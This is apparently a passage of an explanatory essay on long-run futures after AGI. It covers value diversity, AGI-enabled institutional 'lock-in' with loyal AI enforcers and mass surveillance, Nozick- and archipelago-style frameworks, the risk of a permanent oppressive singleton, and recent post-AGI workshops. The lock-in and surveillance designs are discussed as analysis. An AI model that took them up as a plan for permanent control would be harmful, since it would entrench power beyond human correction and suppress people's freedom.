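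Defence is the larger gap in Bostrom's argument. In the example above, the taxed country's share falls to 1%, but its wealth still grows at 8% a year. If its neighbour cannot conquer it, it can keep its policy for as long as its own resources last. It is outcompeted in Bostrom's second sense, because others take most of what was unclaimed, but not in his first. Ensuring that eudaemonic agents have most of the universe would still require something like a singleton. Strong borders might be enough for many ways of life to survive, though nobody knows whether defenders would have the advantage between stars.

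### How rules might be made to last

A treaty that everyone accepts will protect variety only while it remains in force, and governments tend not to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to keep an institution faithful to almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They use "lock-in" to mean an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, but they say little about whether it will happen.

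Past governments have fallen because foreigners invaded, rulers died, soldiers changed sides or new technology favoured other ways of organising society. A world government would face no foreign invaders, and its officials could be AIs that do not age or join coups. Ageing may matter less than it seems, since a then unpublished analysis by Sandberg suggested that dictators who did not age would rule only four years longer on average.

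The first step is to store the aims without errors. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of holding the wrong value at a given point in the file, and that errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with nine copies about once in 80 million. Keeping the copies on different continents protects them from local disasters such as earthquakes.

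A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous. A judge today has to guess what the people who wrote an old constitution would have thought about uploads. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, either uploads of the founders or AIs that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length. When a new kind of case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them compare their conclusions.

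Other AIs would do the daily work. They would have to learn, and learning might change what they want. The institution could reset them often to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise them, and let several make each important decision by majority vote. Voting removes only random drift, because a bad argument that persuades one copy may well persuade them all. A very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, or ban the kind of philosophy that produces them. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that resetting and testing the AIs in this way might be a serious wrong if they are conscious.

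The last step is enforcement. To show that it would be possible, they imagine a separate loyal AI watching each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching one person day and night would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, several times world economic output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall to less than 1% of today's output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

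All this assumes that the institution already has overwhelming military and economic power, and that people have learned how to give AIs the aims they intend. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about resisting natural disasters and rebels, but less sure that nobody has overlooked a source of drift. Their main worry about attacks is that hackers might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than with many. Aliens could overthrow the institution, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

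A stable institution could make a few rules permanent and leave the rest to voters, or to anyone who wanted to try something new, so people's lives could still change. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be needed to prevent a worse kind. If the world had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of falling into a permanent state, the chance of this happening would be 63% within 10,000 years and 99% within 50,000. People who want variety to last may therefore have to make some protection for it permanent before someone else imposes lasting uniformity.

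### Frameworks for people who disagree

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested what such rules might protect. He listed a few dozen very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and thought no single kind of society could be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which anyone may found a community and try to attract members, but nobody may force others to join. A community can be much stricter than the framework, and can even abolish private property, as long as its members have agreed to live that way.

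Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines a chain of empty islands where each group can settle and live by its own principles. A central government stops the islands from attacking one another and deals with harms that cross between them, such as pollution. It also guarantees that people can leave. Children have not chosen their island, so the government makes sure they know that others exist.

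The authority in both schemes has to forbid conquest and captivity, and even these rules can bring it into conflict with the communities it protects. Nozick recognised that a strict community might not want its children to hear about a much freer one. But if they never hear of it, their right to go there is of little use to them.

The authority's work would be much harder if people were software. An upload who wants to leave needs somewhere else to run, and her community could let her go while secretly keeping a copy of her. The authority could prevent this only by inspecting the community's computers. A community might also create minds that cannot want to leave. This would not break a rule against stopping people from leaving, so the authority would need further rules about what kinds of mind people may create.

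Copying also makes it difficult to divide resources fairly. Suppose ten communities of 1,000 minds each receive energy in proportion to their numbers. If one copies its members until it has a million, it will be entitled to 99% of the energy. The authority could limit copying or give each community a fixed share whatever its size. With fixed shares, a community that grows by copying makes only its own members poorer. But someone who leaves to start a new community will have nothing to live on unless the authority takes part of an existing share.

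A right to leave does not keep small communities such as monasteries alive, since their members may move to a popular city until nobody is left. An authority that wanted variety for its own sake could tax the city to support the monasteries. Nozick, who opposed taxing some people for the benefit of others, would have let them close. His framework protects people's freedom to live differently, which may produce a great deal of variety but does not guarantee it.

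### What a protector could destroy

A power strong enough to protect every way of life could also abolish them all. Bostrom himself warns that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global, oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that officials of a totalitarian world state would have no free country to compare it with. Caplan also argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they saw that people in other societies were richer and happier. A world state's subjects would also have nowhere to flee.

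Lock-in technology makes this worse, because error correction and loyal enforcers would serve a tyrant equally well. Suppose a good world government has a 1% chance each century of falling to someone who makes his own rule permanent. Its chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 37%. If the world instead had 50 independent powers and one fell this way, the other 49 would remain if its new ruler could not conquer them.

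Stagnation is a less obvious danger. A government without rivals can decline for centuries without being replaced. Hanson calls this "rot" and compares it to what happens to ageing organisms, old software and legal systems. In a paper written years before Hanson raised this worry, Bostrom argued that a singleton could allow novelty and experiment, and step in only if something threatened its constitution. That requires officials who are confident enough to wait. If they feared drift more than decline, they might stop the development of technology and philosophy altogether. Thousands of existing ways of life could then survive, but no new ones would appear.

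The protector might also reduce variety without intending to. Officials who tax some minds and subsidise others need a test of which lives are worth having for their own sake, and they will probably base it on lives they understand. Sandberg's imaginary being, with its incomprehensible "Consciousness Prime", might fail the test and have to pay the tax. Other minds would redesign themselves to pass. If the subsidy required 20 hours of art a week, minds under competitive pressure would find the least demanding activity that inspectors accepted as art, and most of them might eventually do the same thing.

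Rules that do not require anyone to judge lives would avoid much of this. A ban on attack, a right to leave and a limit on how much any one lineage may own can all protect a being that officials do not understand. These rules would give less help to a way of life that needs a subsidy, but they would be harder to use to make everyone alike. Assadi thinks promoting agreements between powers may be more promising than promoting world government. He also suspects it may be very difficult to prevent an evolutionary future. If leaders have rarely been able to steer history, that is a reason both to expect such a future and to doubt that anyone can prevent it.

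### What the workshops have produced

After the first of the 2025 and 2026 workshops, Duvenaud, one of the organisers, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He wished the organisers had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, and worried that the event would make outsiders think experts had the problem under control. This is one organiser's judgement of a single day, and many of the talks lasted less than ten minutes. It also concerns human interests, and a future that did not respect them could still contain many other kinds of life.

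Reactions to the second meeting, in San Diego that December, were a little more hopeful. One person involved wrote that participants still had no good answers about how the world could be pleasant for humans, but were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the question. Someone else who attended thought the meeting had included fairly little specific discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about them.

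For the third meeting, in May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced talks by Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future", Seb Krier on bargaining at scale and Anton Leicht on "The Permanent Periphery". By early October, the organisers did not appear to have published any findings from the meeting.
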